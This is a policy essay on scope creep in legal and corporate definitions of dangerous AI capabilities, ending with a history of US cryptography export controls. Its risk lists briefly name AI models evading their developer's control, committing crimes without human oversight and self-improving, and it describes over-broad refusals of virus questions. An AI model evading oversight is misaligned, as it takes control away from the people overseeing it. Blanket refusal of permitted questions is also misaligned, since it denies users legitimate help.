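# Preventing scope creep in dangerous-capability definitions for frontier AI models

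## Capability thresholds and what they control

A dangerous-capability definition in a law or company policy states what an AI model must be able to do before special duties apply to it. These duties range from publishing a report to keeping the model off the market. The definitions apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and cover abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. AI companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. The European Union and three US states have since passed laws, and members of Congress have proposed federal rules. A definition can be so broad that it covers ordinary research, speech or political opinion, or so narrow that it misses a dangerous model.

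A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as a set of virology questions or a trial in which people use the model to carry out a task. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a duty or restriction starts to apply. A gate is a rule that makes the training, use or release of a model depend on a test, a safeguard or a permission.

### From a test result to a decision

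Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices, people with only a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" refers to uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get without it. The wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

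Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model crosses that line. It recruits 200 volunteers with some undergraduate biology and sets them harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a pathogen. Half of them work with textbooks and ordinary software. The other half also have the model, with its refusals switched off so that the trial shows its full ability. If 10 of the 100 people without the model finish the tasks, and 12 of the 100 with it, the model has added little and the release can go ahead. If 45 finish with the model's help, the company has strong evidence that the threshold is behind it. (The numbers are invented, but the design is a real one: Anthropic ran trials with novices on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, alongside tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.)

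Different thresholds trigger different restrictions. OpenAI's policy bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For example, the company might add filters that block dangerous biology questions, try to break them, and release the model a few weeks late. If the filters keep failing, it withholds the model. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

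Even in this simple case, the threshold depends heavily on its wording. Someone must decide whether an increase from 10 people to 20 would count as "meaningful", and which baseline to use. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, which keeps the comparison fixed. If it instead used the tools available on the day of the test, testers would compare each new model with a control group already using last year's AI, and uplift would seem to shrink while the absolute danger grew. Anthropic's comparable threshold covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. A model that helped a novice make an agent but not spread it could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

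### The four parts of a gating rule

Any gating rule must specify which models it covers, which capability matters, what harm that capability must threaten, and what happens when a model qualifies. Scope creep, the spread of a definition to cases its rationale does not support, can occur in any of these parts.

Coverage usually depends on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Developers can measure this number and estimate it before training starts. But according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, computation is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and definitions built on proxies for other proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Better algorithms can let developers build a dangerous model that falls below the computation threshold, while a small laboratory can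 exceed the threshold as computation gets cheaper, with a model that has by then become ordinary.

Two versions of California's SB 1047 show how the choice between "or" and "and" determines which error a threshold guards against. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* expected to perform as well as such a model would have in 2024, to avoid missing capable models that needed little computation. The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *and* at a cost of more than $100 million, to avoid covering models that had become cheap to train.

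The capability part of a definition can widen through its examples. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, no longer in force, described models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, "such as by" making weapons of mass destruction easier to produce, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Because these were only examples, an official could have counted a fourth kind of task without changing the text. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common entries in the company policies that METR compared, but Google DeepMind also lists harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale. These additions may be justified, but they move the definition from laboratory protocols and software exploits toward what people say and believe.

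The severity of harm a definition requires limits which capabilities count as dangerous. Many models can help with chemistry homework, but few of those can contribute to mass death. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine frameworks and finds that the US state laws and bills set a high threshold, with minimum numbers of casualties or dollars of damage, while the European rules extend to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Lowering the required harm broadens the definition of every listed capability, even if the capability's own wording stays the same.

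The consequence attached to a capability threshold is its easiest part to overlook, because it can change while the definition stays the same. A legislature may write a phrase to decide who files a report, and another body may later use the same phrase to decide who may release a model, even though no model has become more dangerous.

### Who gates models in late 2026

For the most part, AI companies write their own capability thresholds, run or commission the tests and decide on release, though some of this is now under outside review. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read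 the auditors' reports. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under dates set in December, the companies are to hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, with no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Three states have turned parts of company practice into law. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois its SB 315 in 2026. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, all three rest on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also requires third-party evaluation, which California and New York left optional.

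SB 53 lets large developers set the thresholds themselves, but requires each to describe how it defines and assesses the level at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, with companies disclosing their practices and public bodies checking the claims. But SB 53 also obliges a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If a company's framework promises to withhold any model above a certain threshold, that threshold may become legally binding even if it is loosely worded, and a disclosure law may then also restrict which models the company can release.

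The European Union's AI Act places duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the California bill. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Companies that sign the Act's accompanying Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026, and include fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is greater (compliancehub.wiki, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

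The US federal government has chosen a voluntary route, after some hesitation. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly explored reviewing the most capable models before release. Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press recalled, by analogy with the agency that approves medicines. The order that President Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, rejects that model. Its text, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

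1. Agencies develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, and may give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who receive early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

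Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. On paper, then, the definition gives developers a new option without restricting their existing ones.

How the order works in practice is hard to judge. The administration planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. It finalised the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The text was still unpublished by October 13, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the unknowns and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That label goes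 beyond the order's text, but outsiders cannot check whether the category of covered models has grown, because the test is classified and the framework is unpublished. The government can also restrict models by means other than the order, as it did on June 12 when it used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

Congress may yet add a mandatory check on model releases. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger draft that would let the government block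 the release of certain models it judges unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would hold.

### Why the consequence should govern the wording

These regimes use similar vocabulary for very different ends, and the same phrase may be good drafting in one and poor drafting in another. The reason lies in the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model caught by the wording is truly dangerous, *C* the cost of applying the rule to a harmless model, and *B* the harm the rule averts when the model is dangerous. Applying the rule does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

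*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Reporting a model takes some staff time and may embarrass the company. If that burden is valued at 1 and the harm averted at 19, a reporting duty is justified when at least one in twenty of the models it covers is dangerous. Blocking a release is a far greater burden, because customers, researchers and defenders of computer networks all go without the model. If that burden is valued at 100 and the benefit at 300, at least one in four must be dangerous. A definition that covers nineteen harmless models for each dangerous one would therefore be tolerable for requiring reports but far too broad for blocking releases.

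The formula can also favour broad gates. If a block would avert harm worth 9,900 on the same scale, blocking is worthwhile even if only one model in a hundred is dangerous. Someone who thinks a pandemic is a realistic result of releasing the wrong model can therefore use the same formula to justify a broad gate. Much of the disagreement over wording is a disagreement about *B*, the harm a block would avert.

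Some errors are also easier to correct than others. Officials who receive too many useless reports can see the problem and raise the threshold. If they wrongly block a model, they learn little about what its release would have done. Failing to cover a dangerous model can be just as hard to correct, because a developer who has published the model's parameters cannot recall the copies.

Loose wording causes problems even in a reporting law. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that companies unsure whether a rule covers them may overcomply. Unclear wording also leads to litigation and enforcement that the public pays for. The larger problem is that later laws can reuse a definition for a different purpose. The September accord raises the possibility of codifying its voluntary steps "into laws and regulations". If Congress gave the government power to block releases and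 used the definition of "covered frontier model" in Executive Order 14409 to specify which models that power covers, a classified cyber benchmark designed to invite cooperation would help determine which models the public may use.

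## What scope creep is and how it differs from a justified update

Scope creep is the spread of a definition, or of its use, to cases that the reasons for adopting it do not support. Reusing a reporting definition to block releases would be an example. Expanding a list of dangerous capabilities because a new kind of weapon has become feasible is a justified update. A list that was too broad when a legislature passed it is over-inclusive, but this is not scope creep because the list has not expanded since. A definition can creep even if its text stays the same, if officials start applying it to new cases that the original reasons do not support.

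### Function creep and concept creep

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops studied a related problem called function creep, which occurs in data systems, such as when an employer later uses an entry-card system to track attendance. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had analysed it. He defined it as a change in a data system's proper function that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Each step looks like more of the same, but together the steps produce a different kind of system, and people can reasonably dispute whether it still serves its original purpose. Koops argues that the pejorative label is useful because it draws attention to this change in kind and prompts debate about it.

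Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, argued that psychology's concepts of harm expand "horizontally", to new kinds of case, and "vertically", to milder ones. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. The word later spread horizontally to workplaces and the internet, and vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once. A definition in an AI law can spread in the same ways. Adding political persuasion to a list of weapons and cyberattacks would be a horizontal expansion, and lowering the minimum number of casualties from 50 to 5 would be a vertical one. Drafters can guard against vertical creep with a fixed casualty figure and against horizontal creep with a closed list of causes.

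Haslam did not treat all such growth as a mistake. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) point out in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* that calling severe neglect "abuse" lets people recognise and remedy it, though broader concepts may also trivialise severe harms and constrain expression. Neither idea settles whether a given expansion is justified. The definition of scope creep used here makes the reasons for the original rule the standard for judging expansions.

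### Five routes

A dangerous-capability definition can spread in at least five ways:

1. A legislature adds to the text. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3261, defines a "child safety risk" from chatbots alongside the catastrophic risks of frontier models.
2. Officials reinterpret an unchanged text. An agency that first took "assistance" with a weapon to mean laboratory instructions could later take it to include translating a supplier's emails.
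3. A statute delegates the list to an official. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Moran introduced in the US House, would let the Secretary of Commerce make "any other capability" reportable if the Secretary finds it appropriate "relating to serious harm" to national security or public safety.
4. Evaluators measure things the text does not name. OpenAI proposed that a federal testing centre measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026); California's SB 53 does not name it.
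5. Companies over-comply because they fear penalties. Representative Trahan's office (2026), in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, puts that bill's fines at up to $1 million per violation per day, which could lead a developer to block all questions about viruses instead of only the dangerous ones.

Over-compliance is the hardest of these to see, because it produces no vote or published rule. People may even change their behaviour because of a use that never happens. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* describes how Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government after the World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a data company with ties to US intelligence. Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data.

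Advances in technology can also widen a category without anyone deciding to widen it. The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations dates from 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites projections of roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If most of those models are ordinary by then, a threshold chosen to single out frontier models will have undergone scope creep even though the number never changed.

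### A test for updates

Frontier models are general-purpose, so new abilities keep appearing, and a list of dangerous capabilities that never changed would eventually miss real dangers. A proposed addition is a justified update if it shares the mechanism, severity and evidence that justified the original list. Each condition corresponds to part of the comparison *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). Evidence supports the estimate of *p*, the chance that a covered model is dangerous. Severity determines how large *B*, the harm averted by restricting a dangerous model, could be. The mechanism determines whether restricting the model would avert that harm.

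The FRONTIER Act can serve as the original list, since its definition closely follows SB 53. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be involved in one of three ways: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

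Automated AI research nearly passes. It would cause harm indirectly, by speeding up the arrival of models that can help with weapons or evade control, and the possible harm is at least as severe as anything on the list. The evidence is more mixed. Singer and colleagues report that models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities, but they treat full automation of AI research as a potential challenge. This evidence is enough to justify a reporting duty, which would produce better evidence. The Moran bill would require a report when a model, unprompted, shows that it can materially accelerate or automate AI development and the developer reasonably believes the implications for security could be serious.

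A ban on self-improving AI would need much tighter wording. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether such a ban would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. If it did, a rule meant for runaway self-improvement would also cover everyday programming.

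Election misinformation fails on mechanism and severity. Its harm depends on what many voters read, believe and then decide to do, whereas a weapon or cyberattack does its damage whether or not anyone is persuaded. A corrupted election is not mass injury or property loss, though it may be a grave harm, so the reasons for a casualty threshold do not extend to it. Evidence would also be hard to gather, because evaluators would have to show that a model changes votes beyond what existing campaign tools achieve, and decide which political claims are false. However, whether adding election misinformation would be scope creep depends on the existing list. The European Union's code of practice already includes harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, so the addition would be a smaller step there than in the American bills.

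The FRONTIER Act already covers some mass fraud. It counts "theft by false pretense" when a model commits it without meaningful human oversight, so an autonomous scam that took $1.2 billion in a single incident would qualify. If 5,000 criminals each used a model to write emails that stole $240,000, the total would be the same, but people would direct each crime and no single incident would come near the threshold. Adding this case would remove both the autonomy condition and the single-incident condition, which keep ordinary crime out of the definition. Supporters could still argue that the total loss is what matters, but they would be arguing for a new rule.

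A harm can fail the test and still be important. The Center for Data Innovation notes that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data already fall under other laws, which regulate how people use a system rather than how companies build it. The test also inherits any omission in the original list, so a catastrophic danger with an entirely new mechanism would fail it. Legislators should be able to add such a danger, but they should do so by creating a new category and giving reasons for it, rather than by stretching an old phrase to cover it.

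### Why expect creep at all?

The general argument has four premises: vague terms give officials discretion; officials have reasons to use that discretion against critics; the people affected find it hard to resist; and expansions are rarely reversed. If all four are true, a vague definition will tend to expand, and political opponents of the government will be among the first affected.

Vague definitions leave room for discretion. The Moran bill would cover cyber capabilities that "could pose serious risks" to national security, without saying how serious. But precise terms can be evaded. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could put nuclear weapons in space without putting them in orbit. An AI list with no room for judgement would invite similar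 evasion. Some discretion can also only narrow a law's scope. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let a Commerce Department official raise its computation, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Vague terms therefore make creep possible, but how likely it is depends on who holds the discretion and which way they can use it.

The premise about motive is weaker. An official who resents a company's criticism may well be tempted to read a loose definition against it. But officials also want domestic companies to succeed, and the administration's plan to exempt lower-cost open models would have narrowed its testing scheme. Much scope creep also happens without hostility. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, an essay on Verfassungsblog, Markus Naarttijärvi (2022) traces the growth of preventive surveillance in Sweden to terrorism, organised crime and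 complaints that safeguards were impractical. He does not list silencing critics as a cause. A more defensible premise is that officials expect blame if they let a dangerous model through, while few people notice what they lose when officials block a harmless one. That gives officials a reason to read definitions broadly, but it is no reason to expect that they will target critics.

Resistance is costly for some. The Moran bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million for a violation and treat each day it continued as a separate offence. Yet large companies and trade associations can resist effectively, as the history of SB 53 shows. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes made to meet opposition before the bill passed. Legislators merged the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", exempted risks from publicly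 accessible information, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered. They also dropped mandatory independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. More recently, Anthropic reportedly gave members of Congress a draft bill limiting government action to imminent catastrophic risks (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026).

The premise holds better for independent researchers and ordinary users, who have no lobbyists and may never learn that a company has refused them because of a legal definition. For large developers, the greater danger may be that they negotiate a definition too narrow to cover their own riskiest models.

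The evidence divides most sharply on whether expansions last. Sweden's early-1970s Terrorist Act allowed preventive phone-tapping of foreigners whom the state considered terrorists but could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. In 1988 a parliamentary committee called further exceptions "out of the question". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the later bombings in Madrid and London, the government extended preventive surveillance more widely in 2007 and cited the old act as proof that the idea was not new. It loosened the suspicion requirement in 2015. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) offers the explanation that people get used to small intrusions and that legal standards of what is acceptable then follow what people are used to.

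But security controls have also shrunk. In the 1990s the US government had to revise its export threshold for "high-performance computers" six times within a decade as ordinary machines caught up with it, and it also relaxed its encryption rules. Even in Sweden, the original limit held for about three decades. In 2019, in response to a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the government transferred the power to authorise the collection of communications records from the police to prosecutors.

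Psychiatry provides a larger test of whether written criteria loosen. In *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, Fabiano and Haslam (2020) reviewed 123 studies in which researchers diagnosed the same people under two successive editions of the standard American manual of mental disorders. According to *Kaleidoscope* (2020), a column in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, the 476 ratios of newer to older diagnosis rates averaged 1.0, so rates did not rise overall. Some diagnoses did expand, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the comparison cannot capture entirely new disorders. By analogy, a list of dangerous AI capabilities may expand mostly through new entries, while its existing written thresholds stay fairly stable.

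The argument works as a warning about particular conditions but not as a law of politics. Creep is most likely where one official can add to a vague list, the people affected are poorly organised, and nobody has to review old entries. How often expansions are reversed also matters a great deal. Suppose a sound definition has a 5% chance each year of expanding without justification. If nobody ever reverses an expansion, the chance that one has occurred within 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If courts or legislators instead have a 20% chance each year of correcting an expanded definition, it will be too broad about a fifth of the time in the long run, because 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20. With a 1% chance of correction, the share rises to about five-sixths.

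## Cryptography export controls: how a weapons list reached published code

US export controls on cryptography show how long a government can take to correct an over-broad definition. In 1977 academics learned that the federal weapons list might cover their conference papers. The government kept requiring licences for published encryption code until January 2000.

The concern behind the controls was real because armies, terrorists and drug smugglers can all use encryption to hide their communications from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign messages.

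### From ciphers to conference papers

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the President designate "defense articles", which the State Department publishes as the US Munitions List. By the 1990s the list covered tanks, radar and any cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", as quoted in the federal court ruling *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996). The entry set no minimum encryption strength and required no military purpose, whereas the list covered body armour only if it was designed, modified or equipped for military use.

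Two other definitions extended the controls from devices to information. In the 1977 regulations, "technical data" included any unclassified information that a person could use, or adapt for use, in designing or producing a listed item. "Export" included disclosing such data to a foreign national, even inside the United States. A paper on cipher design could therefore be technical data, and presenting it to an audience that included foreigners could be an unlicensed arms export. The regulations exempted published information, but a footnote made authors responsible for getting government approval before publishing. The exemption protected people who passed on a published paper, but not authors who wanted to publish one.

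In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private member, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its cryptography publications and meetings might break these rules. Academic cryptography was growing fast, and a year earlier Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Two of Hellman's students at Stanford, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, planned to present papers at a symposium that October. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman read the papers aloud while the students stood beside him. At MIT, the inventors of the RSA cipher temporarily stopped mailing copies of their paper. The government prosecuted nobody, and the NSA said that Meyer had acted alone, but his letter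 about a vague rule still changed what researchers did.

In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors of encryption devices, one of them the Wisconsin computer scientist George Davida, and withdrew both within the year. That year, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also advised the White House that requiring licenses for private researchers' cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government bar on expression in advance. In a case about rocket parts, a federal appeals court read "technical data" narrowly, as information directly related to a specific item on the weapons list.

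The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal authority to review papers before publication but settled for a voluntary system. A study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed it in 1981, with Davida dissenting. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes that they were free to refuse. The NSA could then flag a dangerous paper without a licensing law. But the voluntary system left the munitions entry as broad as before, and the dispute returned once researchers began to publish software.

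### The same code on paper and on disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code for several ciphers. The department answered within three weeks that the book was not subject to its export controls. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. The department classed the disk as a defense article and rejected two appeals, the second in June 1995.

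An exemption for public-domain information did not help Karn. The government argued that the exemption covered only technical data, and that cryptographic software was an article in its own right, like a cipher machine. In its *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the U.S. Department of State also made a practical argument, noting Karn's concession that the code on the disk was a few steps away from a working encryption program. Retyping long listings from a book is slow and prone to error, so the disk was more useful to a foreign buyer. But the advantage was small. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, an email-encryption program, and rebuilt the software. The distinction between paper and disk therefore burdened researchers who wanted to publish in the usual way, and only briefly delayed determined foreign users.

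Karn sued, and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing both the wording of the list and the department's decision that a particular disk fell under it. He reasoned that otherwise every disappointed exporter could sue. The department therefore both wrote a general description and decided what it covered, without outside review. The court did consider Karn's free-speech claim, but held that the rule was content-neutral and met the test for laws that restrict speech only incidentally.

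That ruling did not settle the question. The government changed the regulations while Karn's appeal was pending, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court. The reforms of 2000 removed the restriction before that court ruled again.

### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions, and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. As Fletcher (1999) recounts in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, the department first said he needed one for all three. After Bernstein sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the instructions. The instructions restated the source code almost word for word in English, so a rule about what software could do applied to text that no computer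 could run.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein twice in 1996 and again in August 1997. In the third ruling, she held that the new Commerce Department regulations were also an unconstitutional prior restraint. She barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish the program. Two weeks later she suspended that order pending appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

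In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed with her, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion objected to how much discretion officials had. They could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Agencies had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the President, and no court could review the final decision. Internet Library reports that Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but found merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive.

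This opinion is the best-known text of the dispute, but it is not binding precedent. Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew it that September, after the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then changed the rules, the rehearing never took place, and Patel dismissed the case in 2003. Her rulings survive, but as trial-court rulings they do not bind other courts. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls her 1997 decision the leading case on free speech and encryption.

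Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post short encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained encryption software. Judge James Gwin rejected Junger's challenge in July 1998 and expressly disagreed with Patel, as Karn's law firm told the court in Washington (Venable, 1998).

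In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed Gwin, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not decide whether the licensing scheme was lawful, and it sent the case back because the regulations had changed. *Junger* is the only one of the three cases with an appellate free-speech ruling still in force. None of the three settled whether the government could require a licence to publish code.

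### Key length as an objective threshold

Officials also tried a numerical threshold. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible value. With a fixed limit, exporters know whether their software qualifies, and officials have little room to favour one applicant over another. But a limit based on one year's computers becomes outdated as computers get faster.

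In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys per second. The table gives the longest time such a machine would need to find a key at each limit.

| Key length | Role in US export rules | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Quick approval for mass-market software from 1992 | 12 seconds |
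| 56 bits | Allowed from 1997 with conditions, and more freely from the end of 1998 | 9 days |
| 64 bits | Limit for mass-market products from 2000 | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | Never a limit; the shortest key in today's standard cipher | About 10²⁰ years |

The 40-bit limit was already obsolete when the government raised it. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 university workstations. That month the government let companies export 56-bit products, but only if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. The government had tried a similar idea in 1993 with the Clipper chip, but gave it up after strong opposition and after the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw (Castro, 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*).

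Moving from 40 to 56 bits multiplied the work of trying every key by 65,536, or sixteen doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, making up that difference takes 24 years, but most of those years had already passed because the best-known 56-bit cipher had been a US standard since 1977. The EFF's machine broke that cipher in 56 hours, and the government dropped the key-recovery condition that December. The 64-bit figure came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export-control lists. Its members adopted that limit for mass-market products in December 1998 and abandoned it two years later.

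As computers improved, banks and online shops needed longer keys to stay secure, so the same key-length threshold covered more and more ordinary products. The 10²⁶-operation threshold for AI models is projected to cover more ordinary models in the same way.

### How the government narrowed the controls

In late 1996 President Clinton moved export control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which controls dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). According to EFF's *Legal Cases* archive, the State Department routinely denied exports, while the Commerce Department routinely approved them.

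The move alone did little for researchers. Commerce exempted software from control if it was publicly available, came from fundamental research, had an educational purpose or was already on sale abroad, but denied encryption software all of these exemptions. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took precautions against foreign downloads. The new regulations did make clear that teaching or discussing cryptography, even with foreigners present, would not by itself break the rule on technical assistance.

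The larger change came in January 2000, when the government let companies export encryption of any key length to most non-government customers after a single technical review. It also let anyone publish encryption source code without a licence or review, as long as they sent it a copy or the web address.

A separate provision, the mass-market note, removes ordinary consumer products from the strictest controls. To qualify, a product must be on sale to the public without restriction, and users must be able to install it without substantial help from the supplier but not easily change its encryption. The note covers a messaging app in an app store but not a custom system for a foreign ministry. The munitions list had a version of this note in the early 1990s, but it only let exporters ask for a product to be transferred to Commerce.

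Since March 2021, published encryption source code has been outside the export regulations, and people who publish it usually don't have to notify the government. They must still email the government if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved.

The control-list entry still covers encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, which includes the encryption in nearly every phone and web browser. The controls are narrower in practice almost entirely because of the exemptions. An agency that withdrew those exemptions could restore much of the old regime without changing the definition.

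### Why the government retreated

The White House announced the reforms on September 16, 1999, four months after the Ninth Circuit panel had ruled for Bernstein. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) had predicted that the ruling, if it stood, would force the administration to rethink its whole approach. The lawsuits probably explain the special treatment of published source code, which answered the plaintiffs' main complaint. They explain the rest of the package less well, because no court had ordered the government to lift controls on finished commercial products, and officials had been loosening those controls since 1992.

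Commercial pressure fits that longer record better. By 1999 more than 250 members of the House of Representatives were sponsoring a bill to relax the controls, and the administration had already made exceptions for banks, insurers and online merchants. Foreign competition gave companies their best argument, since a George Washington University team had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. But foreign availability alone had not persuaded officials. Clinton's 1996 order stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. The argument became more persuasive when companies could point to lost sales and Congress was ready to act on them.

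Views on how encryption affects security were also changing. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, concluded that wider use of encryption would on balance help the country because it protects businesses and networks from crime and espionage. The administration's view changed less. Alongside the 1999 reforms it proposed $80 million for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence, which suggests that officials still saw encryption as a threat but no longer thought export controls did more good than harm.

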